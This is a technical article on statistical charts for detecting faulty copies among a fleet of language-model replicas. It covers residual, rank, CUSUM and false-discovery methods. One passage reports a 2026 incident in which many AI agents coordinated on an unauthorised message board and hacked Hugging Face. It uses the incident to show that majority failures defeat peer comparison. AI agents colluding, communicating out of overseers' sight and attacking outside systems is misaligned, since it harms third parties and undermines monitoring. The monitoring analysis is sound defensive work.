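A fault that shifts one copy by $\sigma$ moves it only 0.45 standard deviations on its own chart. A Shewhart chart with a false alarm every 370 days would take about 178 days to detect the shift.

Now subtract the mean of the other $m-1$ copies, $\bar{x}_{-i,t}$. The common part cancels:

$$x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_{-i,t} = e_{i,t} - \bar{e}_{-i,t}, \qquad \text{with standard deviation } \sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m-1}}$$

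With 100 copies this is $1.005\,\sigma$, so the same fault measures 0.995 standard deviations. Each day provides about five times as much evidence, and the delay falls to about 44 days.

Epprecht and colleagues illustrate the problem with four simulated streams, in which the common part has five times the standard deviation of the individual part, $\sigma$. One stream drops by $3\sigma$. The common variation largely hides this drop on the stream's own chart, where it is a shift of only 0.59 standard deviations. Subtracting the mean of the other three streams increases the shift to 2.6 standard deviations.

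Subtraction also adds the peers' noise, so it helps only when $\sigma_b^2$ is greater than $\sigma^2/(m-1)$, or equivalently when the correlation between two copies' results is above $1/m$. That threshold is 0.01 with 100 copies and 0.5 with two.

There seem to be no published figures for the variation that all copies in a fleet of language models share. A drifting judge model and busy hours probably contribute to it, and the prompts can too. In the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts, a healthy copy gets the hard ones wrong 41% of the time. If the operator draws 475 new prompts from that mix every day and gives every copy the same draw, the number of hard prompts changes from day to day and moves all the error rates together, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. Subtraction removes this shared variation and leaves each copy's own, which has a standard deviation of 0.83 points.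 The operator can then change the prompts daily without adding noise to the comparison.

### Charts that remove the common part

Mortell and Runger proposed two charts. The first plots the average of all streams and detects changes in the common part. The second plots the range, which is the highest stream value minus the lowest, so the common part cancels. In 1996 Runger, Alt and Montgomery replaced the range with the variance between streams. According to Epprecht and colleagues, this is better when many streams shift, but no faster when only one does.

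Both the range and the variance measure disagreement among the streams as a whole, so after an alarm the inspector still has to find the stream responsible. Epprecht and colleagues instead chart each stream's *residual*, its difference from the average of all $m$ streams:

$$r_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_t$$

A stream's residual from the mean of all $m$ streams is $(m-1)/m$ times its difference from the mean of the other streams, so both measures give the same chart once the limits are scaled to match. As in Boyd's chart, the inspector plots only the highest and lowest values, but an alarm now identifies a particular stream.

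Epprecht and colleagues simulated both charts for several numbers of streams. These are the average delays for 20 streams, in sampling times, with a false alarm from the whole group about every 370 sampling times:

| Shift in one stream | Range chart | Residuals chart | Residuals chart, five readings per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 210.5 | 205.9 | 18.6 |
| 2 standard deviations | 37.7 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
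| 3 standard deviations | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the range and residuals charts differ by less than the simulation error. The residuals chart detects the larger shifts 21% and 27% faster. Both charts are slow to detect the smallest shift, partly because the false-alarm rate is set for all 20 streams combined, which puts each stream's limits at about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 3. Taking five readings per stream speeds up detection far more than choosing the better chart.

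A shift in one stream also moves the average, so every healthy stream seems to move the other way. With 20 streams, this apparent movement is 5% of the real shift. Epprecht and colleagues found that the chance of an alarm on healthy streams alone was below 1% at any sampling time, so this effect is rarely a problem when only one stream has changed.

An operator can also feed the residuals into a chart that combines current and past values. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 streams, an EWMA version introduced in 2021 detected shifts in one stream faster than the EWMA versions of the range and variance charts in nearly every case. The plain residuals chart was better for shifts of about three standard deviations or more. A CUSUM should bring a similar gain. With two sums for each of 20 copies, and the same rate of one false alarm every 370 days for the group, Siegmund's approximation gives a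 delay of about 17 days for a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 206 days for the plain chart.

The newest chart for multiple streams avoids assumptions about the shape of the data. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) records only whether each stream's value is above or below its normal median. The chart adds up these results over all streams and all days so far, standardises the total, and smooths it with an EWMA. When set to give one false alarm every 370 samples, it takes 23 to 30 samples to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of values above the median, and 3 to 6 samples to detect a rise to 70%.

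Despite its speed, this chart is a poor choice for finding one bad copy. If one copy in 100 is always above its median, the share of copies above their medians rises only to 50.5%, and the total doesn't identify the copy. The chart also assumes that the streams are independent. When common variation is twice the individual variation, the daily count across 100 copies varies almost eight times as much as the formula allows, because on many days nearly all the copies are on the same side of their medians.

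The standardised total is also slow to detect late faults, because it includes every day since the first. If 20 streams all rise to 55% at the start, the total reaches a given level in 25 days, but if they rise after 300 healthy days, reaching that level takes 100 days.

### Comparing gauges that measure different trucks

An operator can use probe prompts to give every copy the same test, but each request in live traffic goes to only one copy. *Monitoring Multiple Stream Processes* (Liu, MacKay and Steiner, 2008) describes the same difficulty on a truck production line, where four gauges measure wheel alignment and each truck goes to whichever gauge is free. No truck is measured twice, so a gauge with high readings might be faulty or might have received unusual trucks.

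Liu and colleagues compare the differences between gauges with the differences among trucks on the same gauge. For $m$ gauges with $n$ trucks each, let $y_{ij}$ be reading $j$ on gauge $i$, $\bar{y}_i$ the average for that gauge and $\bar{y}$ the overall average. The F statistic is

$$F = \frac{n\sum_i (\bar{y}_i - \bar{y})^2/(m-1)}{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i)^2/(nm-m)}$$

If the gauges agree, $F$ is usually near 1. The limit comes from a standard table and needs no baseline period, which would suit an operator who has just updated the whole fleet. But the test assumes that every gauge gets a similar mix of trucks, and sticky routing breaks the equivalent assumption for copies.

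The F test looks for any difference among the gauges. Liu and colleagues also propose a likelihood ratio test for the case where exactly one gauge has shifted. When the normal variation is known, the test statistic for gauge $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{nm}{m-1}\cdot\frac{(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This statistic is the gauge's residual divided by the residual's standard deviation, then squared. With equivalent limits, it raises the same alarms as the residuals chart that Epprecht and colleagues proposed three years later.

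A known baseline greatly improves detection when there is little data. Liu and colleagues simulated four gauges with six trucks each, with the false alarm rate set at about one per thousand checks. When one gauge shifted by two standard deviations, the F test detected the shift in 37.5% of checks. The likelihood ratio test detected it in 48.4% without a baseline and 72.1% with one. The range chart, which also needs a baseline, detected it in 63.0%. With more trucks or more gauges, the likelihood ratio test performed nearly as well without a baseline as with one.

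They also tried the charts on ten days of real data from 2,950 trucks, in groups of 50. The range and variance charts raised no alarm, but the likelihood ratio chart without a baseline raised one in the 57th group, where gauge 4 read well below the other three. Gauge 4 also had the lowest average in the next two groups, but the chart was back inside its limit by then, so the evidence of a fault is suggestive at best.

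### Medians and ranks

A single faulty copy can easily distort the fleet's mean. If one copy in 100 starts getting every answer wrong, its error rate rises by 95 percentage points and the fleet's mean rises by 0.95 points. Measured against that mean, all 99 healthy copies appear to have improved by almost one standard deviation. The median moves by about 0.013 points, because an extreme value affects it no more than any other value on the same side of the median.

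This protection adds very little noise. When an operator subtracts the median of 99 peers instead of their mean, the standard deviation of the difference rises from $1.005\,\sigma$ to about $1.008\,\sigma$.

The measure of spread needs protection as well. It is common to divide each copy's deviation by the standard deviation across the copies on the same day. A bad copy increases that standard deviation and so makes itself look less unusual. In a group of $m$ copies, no copy can be more than

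$$\frac{m-1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

standard deviations from the mean, however badly it has failed. For ten copies the maximum is 2.85, so an alarm limit of three can never be reached. An operator with a small fleet should take the spread from a baseline period.

Ranking the copies ignores the size of the differences between them. The operator sorts the copies from best to worst each day and records each copy's position. If all the copies are healthy and comparable, each has the same chance of landing in any position, whatever the distribution of the measurement. One copy must come last each day, so a single last place isn't evidence of a problem, but repeated last places by the same copy suggest one.

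Nelson's 1986 rule for group charts uses this idea. It raises an alarm when the same stream has the highest value, or the lowest, several times in a row. The common part has no effect because it doesn't change the order. But the operator can only choose a whole number of repeats, and no choice gives a false alarm every 370 days. Among 100 healthy copies, the same copy has the highest value twice in a row about every 101 days, and three times in a row about every 10,101 days. Epprecht and colleagues also point out that two faulty streams may alternate at the top and keep interrupting each other's runs.

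Charting the rank itself avoids both problems. If the rank is scaled from 0 to 1, a healthy copy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A fault of one standard deviation raises the average rank to about 0.76, a shift of 0.9 standard deviations on the rank scale. The chart therefore loses little sensitivity to small faults, but even the worst fault can't push the rank above 1, which is only 1.7 standard deviations above the healthy average. A CUSUM of ranks with the usual settings would take four days to flag a copy that had failed completely.

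### Which copies count as peers

The methods above treat healthy copies as *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of results. Exchangeable copies can vary together, as in the two-component model with its shared level. But they can't have lasting differences, such as one copy always scoring slightly worse because it runs on an older chip.

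Suppose a fleet is split evenly between two chip types whose means differ by one standard deviation. Every healthy copy is then permanently half a standard deviation from the fleet's mean. A CUSUM set to give a false alarm on each copy every 370 days would instead give one about every 35 days.

The operator should therefore compare copies that have the same chip type, software version and settings, and measure them at the same time. If the comparison uses live traffic, the router should send them requests at random from the same pool. Matching makes the peer groups smaller, which slows detection only modestly. If an operator divides 100 copies into ten matched groups of ten, the delay in detecting a fault of one standard deviation rises from 44 days to 50.

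When there aren't enough matched copies, the operator can first subtract each copy's own normal level $a_i$, estimated over a baseline period, and then compare the results:

$$(x_{i,t} - a_i) - \operatorname*{median}_{j \ne i}\,(x_{j,t} - a_j)$$

This removes constant differences between chips, but it doesn't help if a busy hour affects one chip type more than the other. It also brings back the errors of a short baseline and the risk of missing a copy that was faulty from its first day.

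Copies with the same chip type and software, in the same server rack, are ideal for comparison while they are healthy, but they also share the most causes of failure. If a cooling fault affects the whole rack, a copy compared only with others in that rack will not stand out. A sensible compromise is to match the hardware and software but choose peers from several racks or data centres.

### Peer comparison among machines that train models

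The best evidence that this works on AI hardware comes from training, where many machines work together on one model. *Minder* (Deng, Shi et al., 2024) describes a system that ByteDance ran for over a year to find faulty machines. A large training job had two faults a day on average, and one fault could stop or slow the whole job. Engineers took more than half an hour on average to find the machine responsible, and sometimes days.

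Fixed limits are unsuitable here because normal readings depend on the job. A chip temperature of 70°C may be normal in one job but a sign of trouble in another that runs its chips at a lower clock speed. Machines in the same job have nearly equal workloads, so their readings rise and fall together, and Minder looks for a machine whose readings don't follow the others'.

Each machine reports measurements such as processor use and network traffic every second. For each measurement in turn, Minder:

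1. smooths the last few seconds of data with a small neural network trained mostly on normal operation,
2. adds up the distances between each machine's smoothed data and everyone else's,
3. makes the machine with the largest total a suspect if the total is far enough above the others, and
4. raises an alarm if the same machine stays the suspect for four minutes.

Minder checks one measurement at a time, starting with those that have been most informative in the past, and moves to the next if it finds no fault. Deng and colleagues keep the measurements separate because a given fault affects only some of them. When they combined all the measurements in a single model, it missed more faults.

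The test of Minder used faults from nine months of real jobs, with the first three months used to train its neural networks. The 150 faults in the data came from jobs with between 4 and more than 1,500 machines. Of Minder's detections, 90.4% were correct (its precision), and it named the right machine for 88.3% of the faults (its recall). When Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, replaced the networks, precision was 78.8% and recall was 76.7%.

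These figures are good, but they somewhat overstate Minder's performance. When Minder named the wrong machine during a real fault, Deng and colleagues counted a missed fault rather than a false alarm, so alarms would send engineers to the wrong machine more often than the precision suggests. The data also include only faults that engineers could confirm afterwards, which may be easier to detect.

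The paper's headline figure of 3.6 seconds is only the time Minder takes to fetch and process the data. An alarm also requires four minutes of unusual behaviour, and the system might run only every eight minutes. With those settings, the alarm comes 4 to 12 minutes after a fault starts, which is still much faster than a manual search.

Minder was nearly useless when a network switch restarted and disconnected 32 of the 600 machines in a training job. The other 95% were healthy, but machines in a training job constantly wait for each other's results, and the disturbance spread to the healthy ones faster than once-a-second measurements could follow. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues deliberately slowed down two of four machines, and Minder found both using measurements taken every millisecond.

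Copies that serve users don't wait for each other in this way, although a router may send a slow copy's requests to its neighbours and make them busier. Deng and colleagues think the method could work for serving if the machines' measurements are similar and faults persist. They haven't tested it there, and sticky routing could make the workloads too uneven.

### When most of the peers have changed

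Only 1% of the faults at ByteDance involved more than one machine. Faults in a fleet of language models may be less isolated, since a bad update or setting can reach many copies at once.

Suppose a share $q$ of the copies shifts by $\Delta$. The mean of a large fleet moves by $q\Delta$, so the changed copies differ from it by $(1-q)\Delta$ and the healthy ones by $-q\Delta$. The table gives the typical difference, in standard deviations, when $\Delta$ is five standard deviations:

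| Share changed | Changed copies, from mean | Healthy copies, from mean | Changed copies, from median | Healthy copies, from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 | −0.1 |
| 30% | +3.5 | −1.5 | +4.4 | −0.6 |
| 40% | +3.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | +2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 58% | +2.1 | −2.9 | +1.1 | −3.9 |

The mean becomes a steadily worse baseline as more copies change. By the time 40% have changed, a typical changed copy is only just at a limit of three standard deviations. The median works well up to that point and then fails abruptly. Once most copies have changed, it is worse than the mean, because it moves close to the changed copies' values and makes the healthy copies look more abnormal.

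The median's advantage also depends on the fault being large. If 30% of copies shift by only one standard deviation, the mean moves by 0.30 and the median by 0.29. The two groups overlap so much that the changed copies don't stand out as extreme values.

With only two copies, the residuals are always equal and opposite, so, as Epprecht and colleagues note, both streams signal together. If copy A is two points above copy B, either A has gone up or B has gone down, and comparing them further can't show which. Adding a third copy shows which one changed if only one of the three has. If two have changed in the same way, the unchanged copy will look like the anomalous one.

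Liu and colleagues tested a similar case with four gauges, two of which shifted by the same amount. The likelihood ratio test without a baseline had extremely low power, because it is designed to detect a single odd gauge. It did not have this problem when two of 24 gauges shifted. If all the gauges shift together, the readings look the same as if the trucks had changed.

An incident in July 2026 shows that a majority can go wrong together. Over several days, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation of the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted about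 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

That is 58% of the group, the share in the table's last row. If an operator had compared each of those 1,200 agents with the group's median, and some measurement had separated the attackers from the rest by five standard deviations, the comparison would have flagged most of the 500 agents that didn't take part and missed most of the attackers.

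The comparison with a fleet is loose. It isn't clear that all the agents were copies of one model with the same settings, and agents built on the same model can still have different tasks. The agents in this case also exchanged messages, so they may have influenced each other. Copies that only answer users' requests have less opportunity to influence each other, but they can still fail from a shared cause.

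### A fixed reference beside the peers

The remedy is to also compare the fleet with something that doesn't change along with it. The simplest way is to chart the fleet's average against a baseline period, as in the first of Mortell and Runger's two charts. Day-to-day variation shared by all the copies makes this chart less sensitive. If that variation has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, a shift of $\sigma$ in every copy is only half a standard deviation on the chart, and a Shewhart chart would take about 155 days to detect it.

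The operator can get a better comparison by keeping one copy, the *reference copy*, away from users, on hardware that has passed its checks and with fixed weights, software and settings. The reference copy and the fleet receive the same probe prompts, and the same judge grades their answers. Subtracting the reference's result from the fleet's therefore cancels the effect of harder prompts or a stricter judge.

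If all the common variation comes from the prompts and the judge, the difference between the average of 100 copies and the reference has a standard deviation of $1.005\,\sigma$, and the delay falls from 155 days to 44. Most of the remaining noise comes from the single reference copy. If that noise comes from random sampling, the operator can halve it by running every prompt four times on the reference, which reduces the delay to about a week. Variation caused by heavy traffic won't cancel, because the reference copy has no traffic.

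The reference copy can fail too. If it diverges from the fleet average, the operator can't tell from those two measurements alone which one has changed. They could keep a second reference on a different machine, or run the reference with batch-independent routines and check that it still reproduces stored outputs bit for bit.

With a fixed reference, the operator can ask three questions about any copy: whether it differs from the reference, whether it differs from its peers, and whether the fleet's average differs from the reference. Each combination of answers has a different likely explanation:

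| Copy against reference | Copy against peers | Fleet against reference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | No change large enough to detect |
| Different | Different | Normal | This copy has changed |
| Different | Normal | Different | All or most copies have changed, or the reference has |
| Normal | Different | Different | Most peers have changed and this copy has not |
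| Different | Different | Different | This copy has changed so much that it moves the average, or it has a fault on top of a common shift |
| Normal | Different | Normal | A small change in this copy, or badly matched peers |
| Normal | Normal | Different | A small common shift, visible only in the average of many copies |
| Different | Normal | Normal | Chance, or trouble with that day's reference result |

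In the fourth combination, the operator should leave the copy running and investigate its peers. The operator can easily resolve the fifth by recalculating the fleet's average without the suspect copy, or by using the median. If the fleet's difference from the reference disappears, only that copy is at fault.

The three comparisons won't raise alarms at the same time, so the combination of alarms can change over several days. The comparison with peers usually detects a fault in a single copy first, because it averages over many copies. The operator should therefore check the other two comparisons again before acting on a peer alarm, preferably with extra prompts.

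A planned update will make the whole fleet differ from the reference. To prepare, the operator can first install the update on a second reference copy, measure how far its results move, and use the new results as the standard when the fleet gets the update.

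## Monitoring hundreds of copies at once

Suppose an operator runs 200 copies and monitors each with a pair of CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations. If each pair has an ARL of 370 days, the charts raise 200/370 = 0.54 false alarms a day, or about one every two days, even when every copy is healthy. If real faults are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, and engineers will soon stop taking them seriously.

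### A limit for the whole fleet

The *fleet-wide ARL* is the expected time until any chart in a healthy fleet raises an alarm. For a fleet-wide ARL of 370 days, each of the 200 charts needs an ARL of about 74,000 days, or about 200 years. The charts are still useful with such a long ARL, because by Siegmund's approximation the CUSUM limit only has to rise from about 4.8 to 10. At the higher limit, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 20 days to detect on average, instead of about 10.

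| Copies | ARL needed on each copy | CUSUM limit | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 days | 4.8 | 10 days |
| 20 | 7,400 days | 7.7 | 16 days |
| 200 | 74,000 days | 10.0 | 20 days |
| 2,000 | 740,000 days | 12.3 | 25 days |

For this fault, and a limit of $h$, the approximation simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx e^{h+1.166}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx 2\,(h + 0.166)$$

Raising the limit by 1 multiplies the ARL by 2.7 but adds only two days to the delay. A healthy copy's sum tends to drift downwards, so each step up requires another chance run of increases, and the probabilities of these runs multiply together. A faulty copy's sum climbs by half a point a day, so its delay grows only linearly with the limit. With $m$ copies the limit has to rise by $\log m$, which adds $2\log m$ days, or 10.6 days for 200 copies. Lorden's lower bound on the delay also grows with the logarithm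 of the ARL.

The Shewhart chart does much worse because it doesn't accumulate evidence from day to day. To reach an ARL of 74,000 days, its limits must widen from 3 standard deviations to 4.35, which raises the average delay in detecting the same fault from 44 days to about 2,500, or nearly seven years. It would still catch a complete failure on the first day.

These figures are for copies that vary independently. If a busy week pushes every sum up together, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms arrive in bursts. Charting each copy's difference from the other copies removes most of that shared movement.

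### Has any copy changed?

An operator may only want to know whether any copy is anomalous, and work out which one later. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when the largest of the 200 sums exceeds a limit, which is the same as running separate charts with a common limit. Another rule, which Yajun Mei proposed in 2010, is to add up all the sums and raise an alarm when the total is too high.

Adding the copies' CUSUMs together also adds their noise. On a healthy copy, a CUSUM that detects only increases averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The total for 200 copies averages a little over 100, with a standard deviation of about 13. One copy with a 6% error rate adds half a point a day, so the total takes about 26 days to rise by one standard deviation. By then the copy's own CUSUM has usually passed its limit. If 50 copies change at once, the total rises by at least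 25 points a day and triggers an alarm almost immediately.

Bai and Li (2021), in *Simultaneous Monitoring of a Large Number of Heterogeneous Categorical Data Streams*, simulated this trade-off with 1,000 streams of categories, such as pass and fail. Each sample contained 100 observations from every stream, and the thresholds gave a false alarm every 370 samples. In one test, the share of one category rose from 50% to 53% in some of the streams. These are the average delays, in samples:

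| Streams changed | Largest statistic | Sum of statistics | Bai and Li's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 317 | 136 |
| 5 | 46 | 212 | 41 |
| 10 | 31 | 129 | 24 |
| 100 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| 400 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

With one changed stream, the sum is almost no better than waiting for a false alarm. The comparison is a little unfair to the sum, because Bai and Li first convert each stream's statistic to a scale from 0 to 1. One stream can therefore add at most 1 to the total, however strong its evidence, whereas a CUSUM can keep growing. Their combined test uses the same conversion, then checks whether the 1,000 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing has changed. It nearly matches the better of the two simple rules with one changed stream, and beats both in all the other rows.

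Two other methods try to get the benefits of adding without so much of the noise. Xie and Siegmund's, from 2013, supposes that each stream has changed with some small probability $p$. If the evidence in stream $k$ is $\ell_k$, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, its contribution to the total is

$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\ell_k}\right)$$

With $p = 0.1$, evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, while evidence of 8 contributes 5.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, therefore contributes almost nothing. Chan's 2017 method also gives less weight to weak evidence.

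Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, compared these methods on 50 streams, with thresholds set for an average run length of about 1,000. When 5 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the largest CUSUM took an average of 44 observations to detect the change, Mei's sum 37, Xie and Siegmund's method 34 and Chan's 44. Mei's sum was therefore faster than the largest CUSUM even with only one stream in ten affected. When 25 streams shifted, the largest CUSUM took 27 observations and the other three methods took 8 or 9. Looser thresholds may explain part of the speed of Xie and Siegmund's method and Chan's, which raised an alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with 3% or 4% for the other two.

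The largest CUSUM works better for detecting a single bad copy in a fleet of 200, and it also identifies the copy. The sum works better when a bad update reaches a quarter of the fleet. An operator can run both rules, each with twice the ARL, but detecting the 6% fault then takes about 1.4 days longer. The sum should use each copy's difference from a fixed reference, not from its peers.

### How many of the flagged copies are healthy?

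When several copies may have changed at different times, the operator needs a list of suspects, and some of the copies on it may be healthy. Let $N$ be the number of copies on the list and $V$ the number of those that have not in fact changed. The false discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(N, 1)}\right]$$

The maximum only prevents division by zero when the list is empty. An FDR of 10% means that, on average, a tenth of the list is wrong. Accepting some false alarms may suit a large fleet better than trying to avoid them all, because one wasted retest matters little if the other nine find real faults.

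It would be convenient to run ordinary charts and promise an FDR of, say, 5%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that nobody can make this promise for every situation. The argument is short:

1. If a procedure has a finite ARL, it is certain to raise an alarm eventually on a healthy fleet. Even a small chance of never raising one would make the average wait infinite.
2. On a healthy fleet, every copy that the procedure flags is a false discovery.
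3. The operator is free to stop and report when the first alarm arrives.
4. A report made at that moment on a healthy fleet therefore contains nothing but false discoveries, so its FDR is 1.
5. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every possible fleet and every rule for when to report. This includes a healthy fleet and an operator who reports at the first alarm, so the worst-case FDR is 1.

A longer ARL doesn't help. If the first false alarm takes 10,000 days on average, the report is still entirely wrong when it comes.

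The share of alarms that are false depends on how often copies develop faults, which no chart can control. Suppose a fleet's charts catch every fault and give one false alarm a year. If ten copies a year develop faults, about 9% of the alarms are false. With the same charts but only one fault every ten years, about 91% are false.

An operator who wants a bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) has to give up one of the premises. Bayesian methods give up the requirement that the bound hold in the worst case. They assume a pattern for when changes occur and control the FDR on average over that pattern. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, the first report from one such method had an FDR of 3.8% when the changes followed the assumed pattern. When half the streams changed together at time 251 instead, the FDR was 92%, mostly because the method had raised a false alarm before the change.

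Another option is to fix the reporting dates in advance, such as every Monday, and use a method that guarantees the FDR at each one. The guarantee covers each date separately, not the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a method of this kind, with a target of 5%, on streams where nothing changed. Its FDR was close to 5% at fixed times but 91% at its first alarm within 400 observations, because the small risks on each date add up.

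Guarantees at fixed dates do have an advantage for fleets that grow and shrink. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, prove one that still holds when streams join and leave. This setting is closer to a real fleet than a fixed list of 200 copies, because operators start and shut down copies all the time. Their method, SHEREF, needs an upper limit on the number of active streams, and the decision to add or remove a stream can't depend on future data.

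Finally, an operator can use a procedure with an infinite ARL, which may never raise a false alarm but is slow to detect faults that start late. In one version that Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe, detecting a fault that starts on day $\nu$ requires an extra $\log(\nu(\nu+1))$ of evidence, which is 13.8 for day 1,000. A copy with a 6% error rate produces about 0.5 of evidence a day, so detection could take up to four weeks longer.

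### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prefer to keep the finite ARL and let the permitted error grow with time. Their measure, *error over patience* (EOP), divides the FDR at the moment of reporting, $\tau$, by the expected time until then, and takes the largest value over all fleets and all rules for when to report:

$$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup \frac{\mathrm{FDR}(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}$$

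If the EOP is at most $\alpha$, a report that comes within $B$ days on average has an FDR of at most $\alpha B$. An operator who wants an FDR of at most 5% over 400 days would choose $\alpha = 0.05/400 = 0.000125$. This also guarantees a fleet-wide ARL of at least $1/\alpha$, or 8,000 days. The FDR guarantee weakens as monitoring continues, and after 4,000 days it allows an FDR of 50%. This may not matter much if software updates force the operator to restart the charts every few weeks.

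The procedure that achieves this keeps one e-detector for each copy, a running measure of evidence whose average on a healthy copy grows by at most 1 a day. It sorts the $K$ copies from the highest value to the lowest and finds the largest rank $r$ at which the value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

It then flags the top $r$ copies. With 200 copies and $\alpha = 0.000125$, the threshold is 1,600,000 divided by the rank. Suppose the five highest values are these, and all the others are below 8,000:

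| Rank | Value | Threshold at that rank | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 | No |
| 2 | 900,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 560,000 | 533,333 | Yes |
| 4 | 310,000 | 400,000 | No |
| 5 | 12,000 | 320,000 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 3, so the procedure flags the top three copies, although none of them has reached 1,600,000. A longer list can include copies with only moderate evidence against them, because each mistake is a smaller share of the list.

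The guarantee follows from the threshold. If the procedure flags $N$ copies, each of them has a value $M_k$ of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, so $1/N$ is at most $\alpha M_k/K$. Adding this up over the healthy copies on the list gives

$$\frac{V}{N} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k\ \text{healthy}} M_k$$

The average of each healthy $M_k$ at the time of the report is at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, and there are at most $K$ healthy copies, so the FDR is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The proof doesn't require the copies to be independent, but it does require each healthy copy's e-detector to stay valid after other copies have changed. Comparing copies with their peers can slightly violate this condition, because when one copy gets worse, all the others look a little better. This can invalidate detectors of falling error rates, but not detectors of rising ones.

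The operator can also use the same e-detectors for the simpler task of detecting whether any copy has changed. The operator adds up all the values and raises an alarm when the total reaches $K/\alpha$. In the example, the top five alone add up to about 3 million, well over the threshold of 1.6 million. This rule has a guaranteed ARL of $1/\alpha$.

To see what the ranking is worth, Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation at time 101. They aimed for an error of at most 5% over 400 observations. The table gives the chance of a false alarm in that time when nothing changes, and the average time after the change until a method flags 80% of the changed streams together:

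| Method | False alarm, no changes | 10 streams changed | 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked thresholds | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Same threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts, no allowance for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

The ranked thresholds need 19 fewer observations when 10 streams change and 35 fewer when 50 do. SHEREF is even faster, but its guarantee applies only at fixed dates, so the theory doesn't ensure that its false alarms in this test stay below 5%.

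Ranking does not help find a single bad copy, because when only one copy shows strong evidence, the threshold is still the full 1,600,000. The e-detectors would then take roughly four weeks to detect the 6% fault, compared with 20 days for CUSUM charts with a fleet-wide ARL of 370 days. Most of the extra week comes from the e-detectors' much stricter limit on false alarms. Their chance of at least one false alarm in 400 days is at most 5%, compared with 66% for the CUSUM charts.

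### Spending a limited number of probes

The charts for 200 copies use 475 probe prompts per copy per day, or 95,000 in total. Nearly all of them go to healthy copies. An operator who uses earlier results to choose each day's probes can detect faults much sooner with the same number.

Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule for this, which Vladimir Dragalin proposed in 1996. The operator keeps testing one stream until its CUSUM either returns to zero or reaches the alarm limit. If it returns to zero, the operator moves on to the next stream, going back to the first after the last. Later work proved that a similar rule is close to the best possible when the ARL is very long.

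In the running example, the daily budget allows 200 batches of 475 prompts. A healthy copy's sum returns to zero after 1.9 batches on average, so a full round of the fleet takes just under two days. On each visit to a copy with a 6% error rate, there is about a 53% chance that its sum reaches the limit before it returns to zero. Reaching the limit takes about 20 batches, which the operator can run within a few hours. If the limit still gives one false alarm in 370 days, the average delay is just under three days, compared with 20 days when each copy gets one batch per day. The three-day figure includes the visits on which the operator moves on too soon.

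This result is calculated rather than tested in a trial, and it assumes that errors in successive batches are independent. If busy servers raise the copy's error rate all afternoon, 20 batches from that afternoon will share much of the same noise. To account for this, the operator could send the same prompts to a few healthy copies at the same time and compare the results. A fault that comes and goes may also not appear while the copy is being tested.

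If an operator who can test several copies at once always chooses those with the highest sums, the same few copies may take up all the tests while a new fault develops in another. Halme and Koivunen mention one remedy, which is to add a small amount to the score of every copy that doesn't get tested, so that each is eventually chosen. There is no simple formula for the best amount, but in experiments small additions worked better than none. Another remedy is to choose copies at random, with a higher chance for those that look more likely to have changed.

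### Confirming an alarm

The results that raised an alarm are a poor guide to how bad the copy is, because the operator noticed them for being extreme. Among 200 healthy copies with a true error rate of 5%, the worst on a given day will typically have a measured rate of about 7.7%, but its expected rate on a retest is 5%. A confirmation should therefore use fresh probes and leave the earlier results out.

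Confirmation can also avoid the longer delay in a large fleet. Suppose the operator keeps the original CUSUM limit of 4.8 and accepts an alarm every two days. After an alarm for a rising error rate, the copy immediately answers 9,500 new probe prompts, and the operator treats the fault as real only if the error rate is above 5.58%. A healthy copy exceeds this threshold in about one in 200 retests, so the fleet has a confirmed false alarm about once every 370 days. A copy with a true error rate of 6% exceeds it about 96% of the time. The average delay stays close to 10 days instead of rising to 20, and the retests add only about 5% to the number of probes.

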